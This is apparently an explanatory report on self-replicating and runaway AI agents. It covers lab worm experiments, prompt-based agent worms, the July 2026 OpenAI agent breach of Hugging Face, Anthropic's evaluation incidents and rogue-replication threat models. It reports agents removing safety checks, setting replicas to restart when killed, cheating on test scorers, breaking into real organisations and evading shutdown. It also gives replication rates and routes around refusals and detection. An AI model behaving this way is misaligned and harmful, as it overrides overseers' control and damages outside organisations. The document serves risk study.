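Guan and colleagues released their worm 15 times onto an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, a mix of servers, workstations and small devices such as cameras and printers. Each run lasted seven days without human help. The agent started on one machine and had no information about the others. On average, it gained full control of 23.1 machines and put a working replica on 20.4 of them. The longest chains reached seven generations of copies.

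The paper gives the share of compromised hosts as 73.8%, and TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt* repeats that figure. But 23.1 out of 33 hosts is 70%. The 73.8% figure matches 23.1 out of 31.3, the average number of weaknesses that the agent identified correctly.

The agent found the right weakness in 82% of attempts but exploited it in only 44%, usually because it had the right idea but wrote faulty code. The worm made up for failed attempts by trying again, often with a different replica. If each attempt on a host succeeds with probability q, the host survives n attempts with probability (1 − q)^n. When q is 44%, that is less than 6% after five attempts. But success rates varied widely between hosts. One host was compromised in all 15 attempts against it, and another in only one of 54. The four hardest hosts accounted for 222 of the nearly 1,000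 attempts, and only ten of those 222 succeeded.

The number of infected hosts grew at a roughly constant rate at first, then more slowly. The worm reached half the network in about five days, spreading to a little over three hosts per day. If the half-network figure counts hosts with a replica, the worm added only about four more in the last two days.

Linear growth is odd for something that copies itself, since twice as many replicas should take over hosts twice as fast. One reason is probably that the easy hosts fell first, which left harder ones for the later replicas. Computing power may also have limited growth, because all the replicas in these runs shared a fixed pool of GPUs. This probably mattered less, since the pool could handle about ten requests at a time for each run, which should have been plenty for the first few replicas.

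### Breaking in was easier than copying

Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, ran the other experiment more than 1,000 times. It gave each agent the name of one server with a single, simple weakness. The agent had to break in, copy a model and its software onto the server, and get the copied model to answer questions. In some runs, a replica from an earlier success attacked another server. Palisade calls these attacks the second and third hops.

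The table leaves out runs in which the agent refused the task. The Qwen models are open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

| Model running the agent | Model it copied | Full control of the target | Working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | itself | 28 of 48 (58%) | 16 of 48 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B, first hop | itself | 30 of 47 (64%) | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B, second hop | itself | 107 of 114 (94%) | 10 of 114 (9%) |
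| Qwen3.5-122B, third hop | itself | 90 of 94 (96%) | 6 of 94 (6%) |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 34 of 36 (94%) | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 35 of 36 (97%) | 29 of 36 (81%) |

The low rates at later hops are for Qwen3.5-122B, which started at 19%, not for the models that reached 33% or 81%. Its replicas broke into their targets more often than the original had, which suggests that they were not damaged copies. Most of the failures came after the break-in, when the agent had to start a second agent to do the copying. That second agent started in only 57 of 107 runs at the second hop and 29 of 90 at the third. When it started but failed, the usual causes were transfers that took too long or an agent that ran out of working memory. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, took control of the target in 45 of 47 runs but never got a model running.

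Guan and colleagues' worm seems to have copied itself more reliably, since it put a replica on 88% of the hosts it had taken over. But the researchers had written special tools for this step because the agent kept making mistakes without them. The replicas in the main runs also didn't need their own model. In a separate test, the agent started with full access to machines with GPUs. It set up a replica with its own model in 22 of 32 attempts (69%), and a replica without one in 30 of the same 32.

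Claude Opus 4.6's 81% success rate is a poor guide to how fast an outbreak would grow. An agent running on Opus can't access the Opus weights, which stay with Anthropic, so it copied Qwen3.5-122B, a weaker model. The next attack would come from Qwen, at Qwen's success rate. The skill is improving quickly, though. Claude Opus 4, released nine months before Opus 4.6, succeeded in 2 of 36 runs.

Refusals also limited replication. Qwen3.5-122B refused the task in 327 of 421 runs at the third hop, so its success rate there is about 1% if refusals count as failures. Palisade could often get around refusals by describing the task differently, and anyone with an open model's weights can train them away. Refusals would therefore be an unreliable safeguard against someone who wants the agent to spread.

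### How fast replicas could multiply

Palisade gives 30 to 60 minutes for each replication. Suppose that every replica makes one attempt every 45 minutes and that suitable targets never run out. If a share p of the attempts succeeds, the number of replicas grows by a factor of 1 + p in each round, and the doubling time is

45 minutes × ln 2 / ln(1 + p)

| Success per attempt | Doubling time | From one replica to 1,000 | Average survival needed for growth |
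|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 1.8 hours | 18 hours | 2.3 hours |
| 19% | 3.0 hours | 30 hours | 3.9 hours |
| 9% | 6.0 hours | 2.5 days | 8.3 hours |
| 6% | 8.9 hours | 3.7 days | 12.5 hours |

Even the fastest of these is about three times slower than Code Red, if Code Red's 37 minutes really was its doubling time.

The last column is the average time a replica needs to produce another (45 minutes divided by p). Code Red's threshold was between 18 and 53 minutes, so defenders have more time against an agent, though perhaps not enough. Palisade cites a median of ten days before a company detects an intrusion, and even a replica with a 6% success rate would make 19 copies in that time.

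In the tests in the table, the agent didn't have to find its next target. Palisade expects the main obstacle outside the laboratory to be finding servers that are reachable, vulnerable enough and equipped with the right chips, but it didn't test that step at scale. It also ran one chain on ordinary rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, where each machine came with the address of the next one. From a single instruction, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself three times in 2 hours and 41 minutes, about 54 minutes per hop. This confirms the pace of a successful copy, but one chain isn't enough to estimate a success rate.

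Guan and colleagues' worm had to navigate on its own and spread far more slowly. It grew from one agent to about 17 in five days, which is roughly four doublings at an average of 29 hours each. Its targets were more varied, and each took hundreds of queries to the language model. A doubling time of 1.8 hours therefore looks like the fastest case for an agent of this kind, though faster chips and better models would shorten it.

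### Weights and chips as the new bottleneck

Slammer fitted into one small packet. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B take up about 119 gigabytes, as much as 300 million copies of Slammer. At one gigabit per second, they take about 16 minutes to transfer (119 × 8 = 952 seconds), well within the 45 minutes assumed above. At a tenth of that speed, they take 2.6 hours, and the transfer alone would then limit how fast the agent could spread. Transfers would be just as slow if ten replicas sharing a one-gigabit link all sent their weights at once. Network bandwidth, which limited Slammer's spread, could therefore also limit an agent's spread inside a single company, though with far fewer infected machines.

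Smaller models ease this problem. At one or two bytes per parameter, the weights of Qwen3.6-27B should take four to seven minutes to copy at one gigabit per second. In a few runs, without anyone suggesting it, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public library of models, instead of copying them from its own machine. Downloading avoids using the first machine's connection but depends on a website whose operator could block the download.

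Chips are scarcer than bandwidth. The model that Guan and colleagues used needs a GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. Qwen3.6-27B ran on one such chip, and Qwen3.5-122B needed two. Guan and colleagues estimate that 15 to 20 million data-centre GPUs shipped in the past four years, most of them with enough memory, but an agent can use only those it can reach and break into. Palisade believes that few internet-facing servers have a suitable GPU so far. If one in ten of the machines that an agent could take over had one, the effective success rate would fall from 33% to 3.3%, and the doubling time would rise from 1.8 hours to 16 hours.

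An agent can partly avoid this limit by borrowing a GPU from another infected host. Guan and colleagues designed their worm to do this, so it can also spread to a printer or a camera. But each GPU in their tests could handle only about three to six requests at a time, depending on the GPU type, and any further requests had to wait. The number of attacks that such a worm can carry out per hour therefore depends mainly on how many GPUs it has captured, and it can't keep accelerating without more of them.

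The main runs did not really test this arrangement. The five hosts that were supposed to have GPUs had none attached, and every query travelled back through the chain of replicas to the first machine, which passed it on to the researchers' shared pool. Guan and colleagues say that the worm has no single point of failure because other GPU hosts take over when one goes down, but in these runs, disconnecting the first machine would presumably have left every replica without a model. The separate test with real GPUs shows that captured hosts can run the model themselves about two-thirds of the time, but it does not show that a network of them would survive losing some members.

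Neither experiment involved money. Renting a chip large enough to run Qwen3.6-27B costs only $1 to $2 per hour, so limited capital would hardly slow an agent that was able to make payments. Whether a rogue agent could buy or rent chips is disputed.

### When the supply of machines is no longer fixed

The patch protected a machine from Code Red, but an agent that adapts its method to each target may get in if it tries enough times. The worm compromised each of the 33 hosts at least once across the 15 runs, so more hosts were susceptible than the 20 or so that carried a replica after a week. With more time, it would probably have spread to more of them.

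Three of the hosts had weaknesses that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training ended. Guan and colleagues gave the agent the published advisories, and it gained full control of these hosts in 41 of 67 attempts. Every newly announced flaw could therefore add to the machines that agents can take over, until the owners install the patch.

These results depend heavily on how the researchers built the network. They planted at least one weakness on every host, so an attacker that kept trying would find one. Any host could also contact any other, which Guan and colleagues call a worst case. Trevor Horwitz, head of security at the firm TrustNet, told TechTarget that inconsistent settings, old systems and security software make it harder for a worm to spread through real company networks.

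Secure machines may slow an agent more than they slowed Slammer. A copy of Slammer lost a quarter of a millisecond on each useless address, while an agent may lose most of an hour on a machine with no usable weakness, although it can probably rule out many machines faster. If only one host in ten were weak, most of an agent's effort would be wasted. Host saturation seems to be a less definite limit for adaptive agents, but it still exists, and nobody has measured where it would lie on a well-maintained network.

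### Crashes and surviving copies

The Morris worm overloaded its hosts because it kept reinfecting them. Guan and colleagues' replicas skip hosts that already carry a replica, and they claim a target before attacking it so that no two work on the same host. Some attacks damaged the target program and left it unresponsive. Later attempts on those hosts also failed, so the damage protected a few machines from infection for a while.

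An agent may also be able to repair the kind of fault that ruined the Xerox worm, whose pieces kept loading replacements that crashed, without diagnosing the crashes. On some of Guan and colleagues' hosts, new replicas stopped as soon as they started because a safety check, meant to keep the worm from running outside the laboratory, didn't work properly on certain operating systems. Several times, without being told to, the agent that had launched the replica read the error message, removed the check and successfully tried again. The network stayed isolated because the researchers had placed the isolation controls outside the machines that the agent could take over.

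Crashes from a design error therefore limit AI agents less than they limited the Morris worm, at least when the error produces a clear message. An overload that builds up across a whole network, as with CHRISTMA EXEC, might be harder to recognise from any one machine.

A partial shutdown failed to stop the worm in one run that Guan and colleagues left out of their results. They had accidentally packaged the worm with a file of administrator passwords for the test network. The agent found the file and shared the passwords with the other replicas, and the worm spread much faster than usual. After 80 hours the researchers shut down the replicas by hand but missed one that still had the passwords, and replicas filled the network again. In two other runs, an agent set its replica to restart automatically if someone killed it, although its instructions didn't include this. Anyone trying to stop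 such agents from outside by finding every copy would have to deal with both missed replicas and automatic restarts.

### Would anyone notice?

Security experts who doubt that such agents are an immediate danger mostly point to the agents' size and the traces they leave. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, one of these experts, Watkins, argued that copying a full language model is nothing like copying a small worm. The experts in that article said that moving hundreds of gigabytes through a monitored company network would probably cause a lot of suspicious traffic.

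Palisade agrees that large transfers, busy GPUs and newly installed model servers are visible in principle. But people regularly install large models on the kind of machines an agent needs, so one more might not stand out. The agents in its tests moved the weights in several ways and set up each copy a little differently, which makes it harder to write a rule that detects every copy.

The experiments can't show whether monitoring would catch a self-copying agent, because they were run without any. Guan and colleagues installed no detection software on their network, and Palisade's servers had no defences. Guan and colleagues also didn't equip their worm to hide or tell it to, and it left regular traces that a monitoring system could have picked up. They warn that a real attacker could tell the agent to avoid leaving such traces. Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, compared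 such test environments to "soft jelly" in a Guardian article quoted by Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*. He thought that even a medium level of monitoring in a real company might make the outcome look far less frightening.

He may well be right about the agents of early 2026. A worm that needs five days to cover half of a small, defenceless network gives its victims much more time than Slammer did. The extra time helps only if somebody is monitoring the network, and with a median detection time of ten days, many companies would probably not notice the worm soon enough. Replicas that use a model running on another machine's GPU would be harder to spot than those that copy the model to each new machine, because they send text instead of hundreds of gigabytes.

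### Worms made of messages

An agent doesn't have to copy any weights if its target already runs an agent. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a text-only worm on OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform with more than 40,000 active installations. OpenClaw agents load their standing instructions from files each time they start, and exchange messages with people and other agents in shared channels. The worm is a message that gets an agent to add the message to its standing instructions and pass it on. Each agent's owner already provides and pays for the model, so the worm needs no new GPUs and hardly any bandwidth to spread.

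Zhang and colleagues ran 2,250 trials with five language models in a private network. In 63% of the trials, the message survived a restart, its payload ran, and the agent passed the message on. The rate ranged from 40% for Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for Minimax-M2.5. Some agents blocked the payload but still passed on the message. Zhang and colleagues call these agents "asymptomatic carriers", and anyone watching only for conspicuous symptoms would miss them.

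When agents had to repeat this kind of worm's message themselves, it became vaguer and less commanding at each step, which limited how far the worm spread. The chains broke off after an average of three hops out of a possible five. The closest earlier case is the corrupted copy at Xerox, but that fault appeared by accident, while language models tend to change a text whenever they restate it.

The limit nearly vanished when agents passed on a link or an add-on that contained the message, because the contents then stayed the same. Those chains averaged 4.1 and 4.8 hops, close to the test's maximum. In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) used language models to write messages that keep their effect even after an agent summarises them. Their worm made three hops on each of three agent platforms and crossed from one platform to another, with no human involved after the first message.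 They report only general trends in how well the messages survived, and they tested two fairly small models, so it is hard to say how much of the limit remains.

Zhang and colleagues also projected how the worm might spread through 40,000 agents. If an infected agent meets k others per cycle and succeeds with a share a of them, it causes ka new infections. With k at 5, that is between 2.0 and 4.2, depending on the model. If operators clean a share γ of the infected agents in each cycle, the infection settles at

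1 − ln(1/(1 − γ)) / ln(1 + ka)

of the population. Cleaning 5% per cycle leaves about 95% infected even with the most resistant model. Cleaning half of them leaves 37% to 58%. The formula also gives the point at which the worm dies out, which is when γ exceeds ka/(1 + ka). Operators would have to clean two-thirds of the infected agents per cycle with the most resistant model and four-fifths with the least.

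The result depends on the assumption of five contacts per cycle. With one contact per cycle, cleaning 29% to 46% would be enough. A cycle also has no fixed length. Zha and Wang found that the speed of their worm depended mainly on how often an agent checks for scheduled work, which can be every few minutes or much less often.

Prevention worked better than cleaning in these tests. OpenClaw has a setting that isolates an agent from the rest of its machine, and it stopped Zhang and colleagues' worm completely. The researchers then examined publicly available OpenClaw configurations and found none in which the owner had turned on the controls that could break the cycle.

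## Incidents with AI agents in 2026 and what ended them

In the laboratory tests, researchers told agents to break in and spread, but in several incidents in 2026, agents got into the systems of real organisations that nobody had asked them to attack. The largest was in July, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the public library of AI models.

OpenAI published a technical report on the attack, Hugging Face published a detailed timeline, and three outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, investigated it independently. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 agent transcripts and a copy of the agents' messages to each other. They took no payment but accepted free computing credits, and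 OpenAI could remove non-public information. There was far too much text for three people to read, so they left most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The model made mistakes, some of which they caught late, so their counts are best treated as approximate.

### How isolated agents found each other

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran each agent in its own sealed-off environment without internet access. But all of them could reach a shared server that supplied software packages, and an agent could leave traces there that others could read.

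Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of them, or 22% of the set. An agent stuck on such a task tended to look for a way around it, and the shared server was one of the few things it could access. Those 198 tasks account for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other.

Agents had behaved this way before the July tests. During training runs in May, agents left notes on the server asking for missing files, and by 26 May some had used the server to reach the internet. An internal team noticed both behaviours at about that time, more than six weeks before the attack.

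### The alert of 27 June and the outage of 4 July

On 26 June agents gained administrator control of the package server. The next day a security tool flagged scanning inside the research network. OpenAI's responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the server as a message board and a route to other machines. The on-call staff advised against stopping the run, saying it was unnecessary.

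The agents kept control of the server for another week. Late on 4 July, their own traffic overloaded the server and took it down. Responders investigating the outage the next day found an administrator account and programs that the agents had installed. The responders took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials.

This is the incident's clearest case of a self-inflicted crash, and like the Morris worm's overload, it helped by getting people's attention. Nobody had acted on an accurate security alert, but people did act when a server broke, perhaps because somebody has to fix a broken server whatever the cause.

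OpenAI blocked the known flaws, brought a rebuilt server online early on 6 July, and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July, agents reached the internet again. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or see why it mattered. The rebuild had erased the old messages, but agents soon found another way to leave new ones.

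### From a message board to an attack

The main message board of the July incident began at about 23:00 UTC on 8 July, when an agent with an impossible task posted a request for ideas. Wijk and colleagues found that 53 agents had posted there within three hours and 76 within six. The number doubled about every half hour on average in the first three hours, faster than the Code Red worm, then grew by less than half in the next three. The number of agents rose again as OpenAI launched new batches on 10 and 11 July, and by 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

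Recruitment through the board seems to have run out of susceptible agents, then resumed when new ones arrived. The agents didn't need to copy themselves, because OpenAI was launching tens of thousands of them, which could be recruited through the board. Those susceptible seem to have been mainly agents with impossible tasks and enough time to go looking. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent.

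The agents were trying to cheat on the test. Within hours they worked out how to produce the correct answers, but they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI had set up no such check, so the agents could have submitted the answers and passed. Their mistake prolonged the incident, because they went looking for information about the scorer and thought Hugging Face might have some.

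Hugging Face's timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), also describes an attempt to cheat, but one motivated by a guess that the company might host the test's solutions. Both motives appear in the transcripts. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 mentioned access to the scorer or information about it, and 89 mentioned solutions or records of earlier attempts.

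On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face users' login credentials exposed on the internet and shared them on the board. Early on 11 July an agent extracted confidential data from one of Hugging Face's servers. That afternoon agents began running commands on the company's production machines, and in under 13 hours they had administrator-level access to several groups of servers. About 700 agents took part, including more than 90% of the 533 that had already been active on the board for some hours.

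Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Another continued the attack but decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines.

The agents downloaded four private code repositories and some private data, but Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign of tampering with its public models or datasets. The agents had enough access to do much more damage, and none of the five limits explains why they didn't. They were looking for clues about a test, so they had little reason to destroy anything. Some stopped looking when they didn't find the clues.

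### What ended the attack

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that Wijk and colleagues had identified as the most important coordinators of the attack. The agents probably hadn't run out of computing budget, because they came from batches with different starting times and nobody on the board had mentioned a common deadline. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process ended them, but don't know what it was. The event isn't in OpenAI's own timeline. It was an outside stop if a person or a safety system caused it, but luck if the cause was a fault in the computing system.

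Messages dropped off sharply, but the intrusion continued. Later on 12 July the remaining agents collected more of Hugging Face's credentials and entered its private network, and shortly after midnight they downloaded its source code. The attack had lost its leaders almost a day earlier, but by then the other agents had access, tools and shared notes, and evidently needed little direction.

Hugging Face ended the attack on its systems on 13 July by cutting off the agents' access, after an AI-assisted monitoring system had flagged the intrusion. The last action the company could recover took place at 14:14 UTC, according to an excerpt in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. That was about two and a half days after the first disclosure of confidential data. The attack fell on a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious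 one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

Hugging Face also had trouble investigating the incident. It wanted to use AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, but the safeguards on the commercial models it tried first blocked real attack data because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company switched to an open-weight model on its own machines and finished in hours what it says would normally take days.

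Hugging Face had shut the agents out without knowing whose they were. OpenAI didn't know either, and on 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Meanwhile, OpenAI's agents were still active inside its own research network. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to discover them, but staff didn't begin stopping the ExploitGym runs until five and a half hours after the alert. In that time, agents took control of one of the underlying machines and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys.

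On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and the two companies matched their evidence. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and blocked the tests from running.

Stopping the agents was harder than stopping one program. By 23 July OpenAI's staff had reported every job using that family of research models shut down, but on 29 July they found another version still running, much as Guan and colleagues had missed a replica in their laboratory. Searching for running copies also wouldn't have removed the keys and tools that earlier agents had left on the package server. On 19 July agents based on a different model found these and used them to regain administrator control. A runaway process like this can restart from what its agents left behind, even after all of them have stopped.

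### Whether budgets slowed the agents

Each agent had a computing budget, some large enough for several days of work. The agent that started the message board had less of its budget left than a newcomer with the same task, so it sent the newcomer its notes. The newcomer then assigned work to other agents and directed efforts involving hundreds of them. Running out of budget could end an agent's work, but the agent's findings stayed on the board, and OpenAI kept supplying new agents to use them.

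Nearing the limit even made some agents more willing to take risks. Wijk and colleagues describe recruiters that looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to run experiments likely to ruin those agents' own tasks. When one agent with a large remaining budget hesitated to give it up, others urged it to do so for the good of the group.

Smaller budgets might still have helped. OpenAI found that the longer an agent could work, the more likely it was to probe its surroundings and end up on the message board. The tasks may partly explain this, since agents work longest on the ones they can't solve. But a cap on the whole group would probably have helped more than a cap on each agent, because an agent can't get around a group cap by passing on its notes.

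### Crashes, congestion and visible symptoms

Crashes stopped individual agents. Some broke their own machines while testing ways to alter the records of their actions. On 9 July one agent volunteered for an experiment that might crash its machine beyond recovery, and it never reported back. Within about ten minutes the others were warning each other not to repeat the test, whereas copies of the Morris worm had no way to learn from each other's failures.

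Waves of unexplained resets also set agents' memories back to an earlier state. In response, agents kept backup notes on the board, and one built an automatic monitor to record when the resets happened. The main list of messages also grew so long that reading it meant loading 14 megabytes, so some agents set up separate mailboxes. After the outage of 4 July, neither crashes nor a shortage of network capacity seems to have held up the group for long.

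Anyone who read the agents' messages, or the reasoning text that the models produce before they act, could have seen them writing openly about cheating. OpenAI says that the system it now uses to monitor this text would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI made that judgment in hindsight, and the alert of 27 June shows that a warning may not be enough. OpenAI has since told its staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. It is also working on a way to end a test automatically when nobody responds.

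The agents weren't trying to hide from people, which helped the investigators. About 7% of the transcripts contained disguised actions, but these were small trials, and the stated aim was always to fool the automated scorer. Agents that set out to deceive their operators could have made the visible symptoms much less useful.

### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The models were told to find a hidden piece of data in a simulated network and that they had no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that ran the tests.

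In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four, it recognised at some point that the system was real but continued. Anthropic doesn't mention anything that stopped these attacks early.

In another run, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public registry of Python software. The package ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company that routinely scans new packages. The code sent that company's credentials back to the model, which used them to get further into the company's systems. PyPI's automatic security checks removed the package after about an hour. This outside stop was fast compared with those in the other incidents, but the damage had already reached a company with no connection to the run.

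In the last run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It then recognized that the system was real and unrelated to the exercise, and stopped without being told to. No worm had this limit, because a worm can't notice that it is in the wrong place. It is hard to know how far to rely on it, since Mythos 5 had also considered whether it was on the real internet and correctly noted that publishing the package would then be a real attack, but convinced itself that it wasn't. Anthropic notes that its newest model behaved best, but warns against reading much into three uncontrolled cases.

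### When an agent runs out of money

The Mythos 5 run was also a small test of finite capital as a limit. The model needed an account to upload the package, an email address to open the account, and a phone number to get the email address. It couldn't find a free number, and it tried several ways of getting money for one, which all failed. It then found another email provider that was free and didn't require a number, so the lack of money only added some extra steps.

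Another agent found a free model elsewhere after its assigned account ran out of credit. In both cases, the limit applied to only one way of doing the job. An empty account stops an agent only if everything it needs costs money, and much of what is on the internet is free. An agent that needs a rented GPU for weeks may find fewer substitutes than one that needs an email address.

In none of the OpenAI or Anthropic incidents did a spending cap or rate limit stop a runaway agent. Budgets ended some agents' work, but no incident is reported to have ended that way. The closest case to an agent's own load ending an incident is the outage of 4 July. Stops by a spending cap or rate limit may not be rare, though. If an agent gets stuck in a loop overnight and stops when the credit runs out, its owner is left with a bill and has little reason to publish a report, so cases where limited money stopped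 an agent are probably the most likely to be missing from the record.

### How long it took people to notice

Other cases took much longer to discover than the attack on Hugging Face. On 18 June an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of it in August, after the alert of 27 June and the shutdowns of July.

The table compares the delays with that of the Morris worm. For the Hugging Face attack, the delay starts at the first disclosure of confidential data on 11 July.

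| Incident | Who noticed | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Morris worm, 1988 | Staff at Berkeley | 1 to 5 hours, depending on the source |
| Takeover of OpenAI's package server | OpenAI's monitoring tool | About a day |
| The same takeover | OpenAI's staff, after the outage | 9 days |
| Attack on Hugging Face | Hugging Face | At most 2.5 days |
| The same attack | OpenAI, as the source | 9 days |
| Access to the Medicare portal | OpenAI | 6 to 11 weeks |
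| Earliest of Anthropic's incidents (April) | Anthropic | 12 to 16 weeks |

The agents of 2026 generally went unnoticed for far longer than the Morris worm did in 1988. The main reason is probably that the worm made computers unusable, whereas most of the agents left their targets working. The one time OpenAI's agents knocked out a server, staff found the takeover within a day.

The delays had different causes. OpenAI had an alert about its package server within about a day, and its responders understood where the activity came from, but they made the wrong decision about what to do. Anthropic had the transcripts for months and found all three incidents within a day of starting to look. Faster detection tools would have made little difference in either case unless someone had looked at the results and been ready to stop the tests.

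The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed anything, so the list of known incidents may be incomplete. Hugging Face happened to notice an intrusion, its announcement helped OpenAI recognise its own agents, and OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its records. If Hugging Face had missed the attack, the Anthropic incidents might still be unknown. Other developers may have similar cases in transcripts that nobody has read.

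### How far tests can stand in for real runaways

Measured rates of agent misbehaviour depend heavily on what investigators look for. The UK AI Security Institute counted any unsanctioned action and recorded 19, in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%). Anthropic counted break-ins at real organisations and found them in six of 141,006 runs (about 0.004%). Neither rate measures how often agents would do these things in everyday use.

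Most of these incidents arose in tests of hacking ability, for which the developers had switched off some of the usual safeguards to see what the models could do. OpenAI reports that in the same kind of test, agents running with the instructions and software setup of its public products were over 100 times less likely to compromise systems outside their task. Anthropic says that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour it found. Both are companies' claims about their own products, and OpenAI calls some of its results preliminary. The safeguards probably do make some difference, but someone running an open-weight model could leave them out.

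The developers also supplied the computing power. OpenAI's agents didn't have to find a GPU, rent a server or pay for electricity, so the incidents hardly tested whether those needs would hold back an agent on its own. Because OpenAI owned the machines, it could stop the tests and lock away the model once it understood what was happening, though it overlooked one version for several days. If the agents had been spread over other people's machines, nobody could have shut them down this way.

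## Arguments over whether money, chips and shutdown would limit rogue agents

OpenAI could end the July 2026 incident because it owned the machines its agents ran on. A rogue agent, meaning one outside anyone's control, would have to find money and chips elsewhere. Nobody has publicly reported one that kept itself going this way, so the debate about what would stop a rogue agent relies more on estimates and arguments than on observation.

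### How a few escaped agents could become many

METR, then known as ARC Evals, proposed a threat model called "autonomous replication and adaptation" in July 2023. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) summarises it as an agent making money through freelance work or cybercrime, using the money to get computing power, and creating copies of itself. The agent doesn't have to steal its own weights, because the copies can use a developer's model over the internet, but in that case the developer can stop them by closing the account.

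Clymer, Wijk and Barnes (2024) worked out a fuller version for METR in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*. Agents first get loose, for instance because someone steals or publishes a model's weights. They then earn or steal money, buy computing power, multiply, and spread out so that the authorities can't easily shut them down. One possible source of money is business email compromise, in which fraudsters pose as a colleague or supplier to obtain a payment. Clymer and colleagues estimated that with 5% of that market, rogue agents would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. They thought agents could use shell companies to get past basic identity checks on chip purchases. Agents could also buy gaming GPUs from ordinary shops, and by their estimate such chips made up about 10% of the computing power then used to run AI models.

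Clymer and colleagues found no decisive barrier to large-scale replication. They knew of no step at which a sufficiently competent agent would be sure to fail, though the agents of 2024 were not that competent. This is a weaker claim than a forecast that large-scale replication will happen.

Their revenue figure implies a ceiling, though. Suppose that all rogue agents together can take M dollars a year from their victims, and that each needs a GPU costing c dollars a year. As the population grows, each agent's share of the money shrinks, and growth stops when that share only just pays the rent, at

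n = M / c

agents. If M is $200 million and a GPU rents for $1 to $2 per hour, c is between $8,760 and $17,520, and the money supports roughly 11,000 to 23,000 agents. This ceiling works like host saturation, because it caps the population without ending it. Knight Capital's faulty program was using up a fixed stock of capital, but an agent that covers its rent can continue for as long as the income lasts.

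In a rogue-replication version of *AI 2027*, a scenario about the near future of AI, self-replicating agents spread without human oversight from mid-2026. Agents did break into other organisations' systems that summer, but they ran on computing power that their developers or testers supplied. No self-supporting population of agents has been found.

### Earning a dollar an hour

Segerie (2024) argued in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* that people working on AI safety were neglecting this danger, and called for a nonproliferation treaty. Much of the essay's argument depends on whether an agent can earn enough to rent a GPU, which it puts at $1 per hour. If one agent can reliably earn that much, its copies can too.

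Evidence since then is mixed. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) describes a test in which testers gave Claude Opus 4.7 $5,000 and four days of internet access, and told it to make as much money as possible. It made no money in any of four runs.

Agents have done better at jobs that someone else has defined. The Center for AI Safety tests them on tasks like those posted on freelance websites. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports that the top models now do passable work on about a fifth of the tasks, up from a 2.5% success rate for the best agent a year earlier. An agent that fails four jobs out of five would struggle to keep clients, but another year of similar progress would change that.

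The highest earnings so far come from a simulation. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 had an average final balance of $11,182 after a simulated year of running vending machines against other AI models. That is $1.28 per hour, about the hourly rent of one GPU. The model reached that balance partly by inventing supplier bids and breaking agreements with its rivals, which might have had consequences in a real market.

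Even a competent rogue agent might not make a profit from honest work. Companies can run the same models legally, with cheaper chips and no need to hide, and competition among them would push the price of AI labour down towards the cost of the computing power. A rogue agent with higher costs would then lose money on every job. Fraud faces less of this competition, although human criminals with their own AI models would target the same victims.

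An agent that steals computing power doesn't need an income. This is probably the biggest change in the argument since 2024, when estimates of revenue seemed central. The worm that Guan and colleagues built in 2026 ran on captured machines, so the limit on such an agent is the number of suitable chips it can reach and keep.

### Blocking the purchases

Sceptics replied in 2024 that the police may struggle to stop the crimes but could fairly easily stop agents from paying for computing power. Powerful chips come from few suppliers, and a customer spending millions of dollars on them attracts attention.

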